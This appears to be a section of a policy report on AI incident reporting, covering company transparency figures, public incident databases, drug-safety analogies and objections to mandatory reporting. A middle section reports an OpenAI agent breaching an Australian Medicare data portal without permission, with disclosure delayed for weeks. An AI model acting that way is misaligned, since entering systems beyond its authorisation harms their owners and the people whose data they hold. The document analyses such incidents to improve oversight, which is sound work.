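OpenAI's transparency page lists 126,597 child-exploitation reports for January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, so OpenAI's only choice was whether to publish the total. The page also lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files and 620 for other account data. It gives no figure for how often OpenAI approached the police.

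OpenAI separately reported more than 200 police referrals between July and September. In February, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, O'Leary had promised Canadian ministers that OpenAI would work on being open about its reports to the police. No other large assistant company appears to publish a comparable number, and none appears to publish failure rates by language for real conversations.

Companies also publish some figures because the law requires it. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains the data the company must release about illegal content and breaches of its terms in Europe. One piece of content can lead to several actions, and OpenAI records some warnings to users under the heading for suspensions, so the number of actions doesn't show how many conversations were harmful. Some figures are broken down by country, but this doesn't show how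 well the safeguards work for a language group within a country, such as Tamil speakers in Germany.

For each language and type of harm, a more useful report would give the number of conversations that reviewers sampled, the number of confirmed failures and the estimated failure rate with its margin of error. It would also show how many serious cases the company first learned about from outsiders. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of distress came closest to this, but lacked a breakdown by language.

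### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government was not told until September, at least nine weeks later. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). During a delay like this, the system's owner cannot check what the intruder saw or fix the weakness before someone else finds it.

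The delay could have come from slow detection, slow disclosure or both, and the two problems need different remedies. If a company doesn't notice what its agent did, it needs better monitoring. If staff notice but spend weeks establishing the details, the company needs a rule requiring them to send a first warning before they finish investigating.

None of the five rules in the table would clearly have got a warning to Australia sooner. Because its effects were minor, the breach would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California or New York. The European code's five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but those reports go to Brussels. None of the five requires a developer to tell the victim. Data-breach laws generally require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, which it can't do if it doesn't know about it. A company whose agents can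 act on other people's systems should therefore set its own deadline, such as 24 hours, for telling the owner of any system an agent enters without permission.

### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a link to a news story or other public document, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. The entry on Tumbler Ridge, for example, includes O'Leary's letter. An entry can rest on an unproven accusation, such as the one in this entry's title, that OpenAI "allegedly" did not alert the police. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news reports.

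Both collections depend on someone making a case public. A lawsuit in California or a celebrity's complaint can produce dozens of articles, while a death that only a Swahili radio station covered may never appear in either.

Suppose an assistant causes 200 serious injuries a year among its English speakers and 200 among its Swahili speakers, who send a tenth as many messages. If one English case in 20 and one Swahili case in 200 reaches a database, the database will contain ten English cases and one Swahili case. Dividing those counts by the number of messages would make the two languages look equally safe, although the injury rate is ten times higher in Swahili. Outsiders can't do this calculation anyway, because companies don't publish the number of messages by language.

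The databases are better for learning what can go wrong. A company can turn each new entry into a test for its own assistant. For entries about its own product, it can also check how many of the cases its monitoring had found before they became public.

### How drug regulators look for patterns

Drug regulators also face incomplete reporting, and they reduce the problem by pooling reports. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send suspected side effects to shared databases, and US rules give manufacturers 15 days to report a serious one that is not on the label. Many cases still go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

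Analysts can learn something from such data by comparing the mix of reports. Imagine a shared database with 40,000 reports about all assistants, of which 2,000 concern self-harm. One assistant accounts for 4,000 of the reports. If its mix were typical, the expected number of self-harm reports about it would be

4,000 × 2,000 / 40,000 = 200

If the database contains 500, that is 2.5 times the expected number and a reason to investigate. The assistant might be more dangerous, have more teenage users or have been in the news. The comparison doesn't require user counts, but it doesn't give a rate of harm. It works only if companies describe incidents in the same way.

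Regulators also compare the number of cases with the number they would expect if the product had no effect. At a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 people a year, close to the world average, about 10,000 of the 100 million users in the running example would die by suicide each year even if the assistant influenced no one. Nearly all of them would have used it in their last days, because these users write to it daily. Someone's use of the assistant shortly before dying is therefore no evidence that it contributed.

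By the same calculation, chance alone would typically move the yearly number of suicides by about 100 in either direction, so 100 extra deaths caused by the assistant would be hard to detect even with perfect death records. Not knowing the users' ages and countries would add much more uncertainty. Besides comparing users of different versions, investigators would need to read individual conversations for signs that the assistant encouraged or discouraged suicide.

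AI assistants have no equivalent of a shared drug-safety database. California, New York and the EU each collect their own reports, and the two states will anonymise their yearly summaries, so readers may be unable to compare companies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop urge governments to link incident reports with data on how people use AI, which would supply the usage totals that incident reports lack.

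### Objections to mandatory reporting

Opponents of wider duties can argue that regulators would receive too many reports. If a company had to report all 500 dangerous replies a day, a regulator would receive 182,500 reports a year about one product, more than a small office like New York's could read. A two-level system would avoid most of this. Companies would report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous new jailbreaks individually, and send quarterly totals for everything else. They would also need to give the number of conversations checked and the error rates, or the totals would be as hard to interpret as SB 243's count of notices.

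*Liability* is a harder problem. A company facing dozens of lawsuits will fear that a report could be treated as an admission of fault, and an exemption from public-records requests probably won't stop a court from ordering the company to hand it over. US drug rules partly address this by stating that a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, and an AI law could do the same. Reporting duties can also discourage monitoring. SB 53's 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that looks less carefully has fewer incidents to report. Legislators could require a minimum level of monitoring and have auditors check it.

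The privacy objection is strongest when a regulator wants the conversations themselves. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, support mandatory reporting but warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI limits political freedom. They mention the option of monitoring usage only in high-risk industries and in businesses that deploy autonomous agents. They also point out that Britain's statistics office receives anonymised payment data from card companies, so governments can learn from sensitive records without seeing names.

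Most reports about an assistant would not need a transcript. A regulator could start with the type of harm, the language, the model version and what the company did about it, and ask for the conversation only when investigating a death or serious injury. Small totals can also identify someone. One self-harm case in a language with 300 local speakers may let neighbours guess who it was, so the public version should combine such cases while the regulator receives the separate figures.
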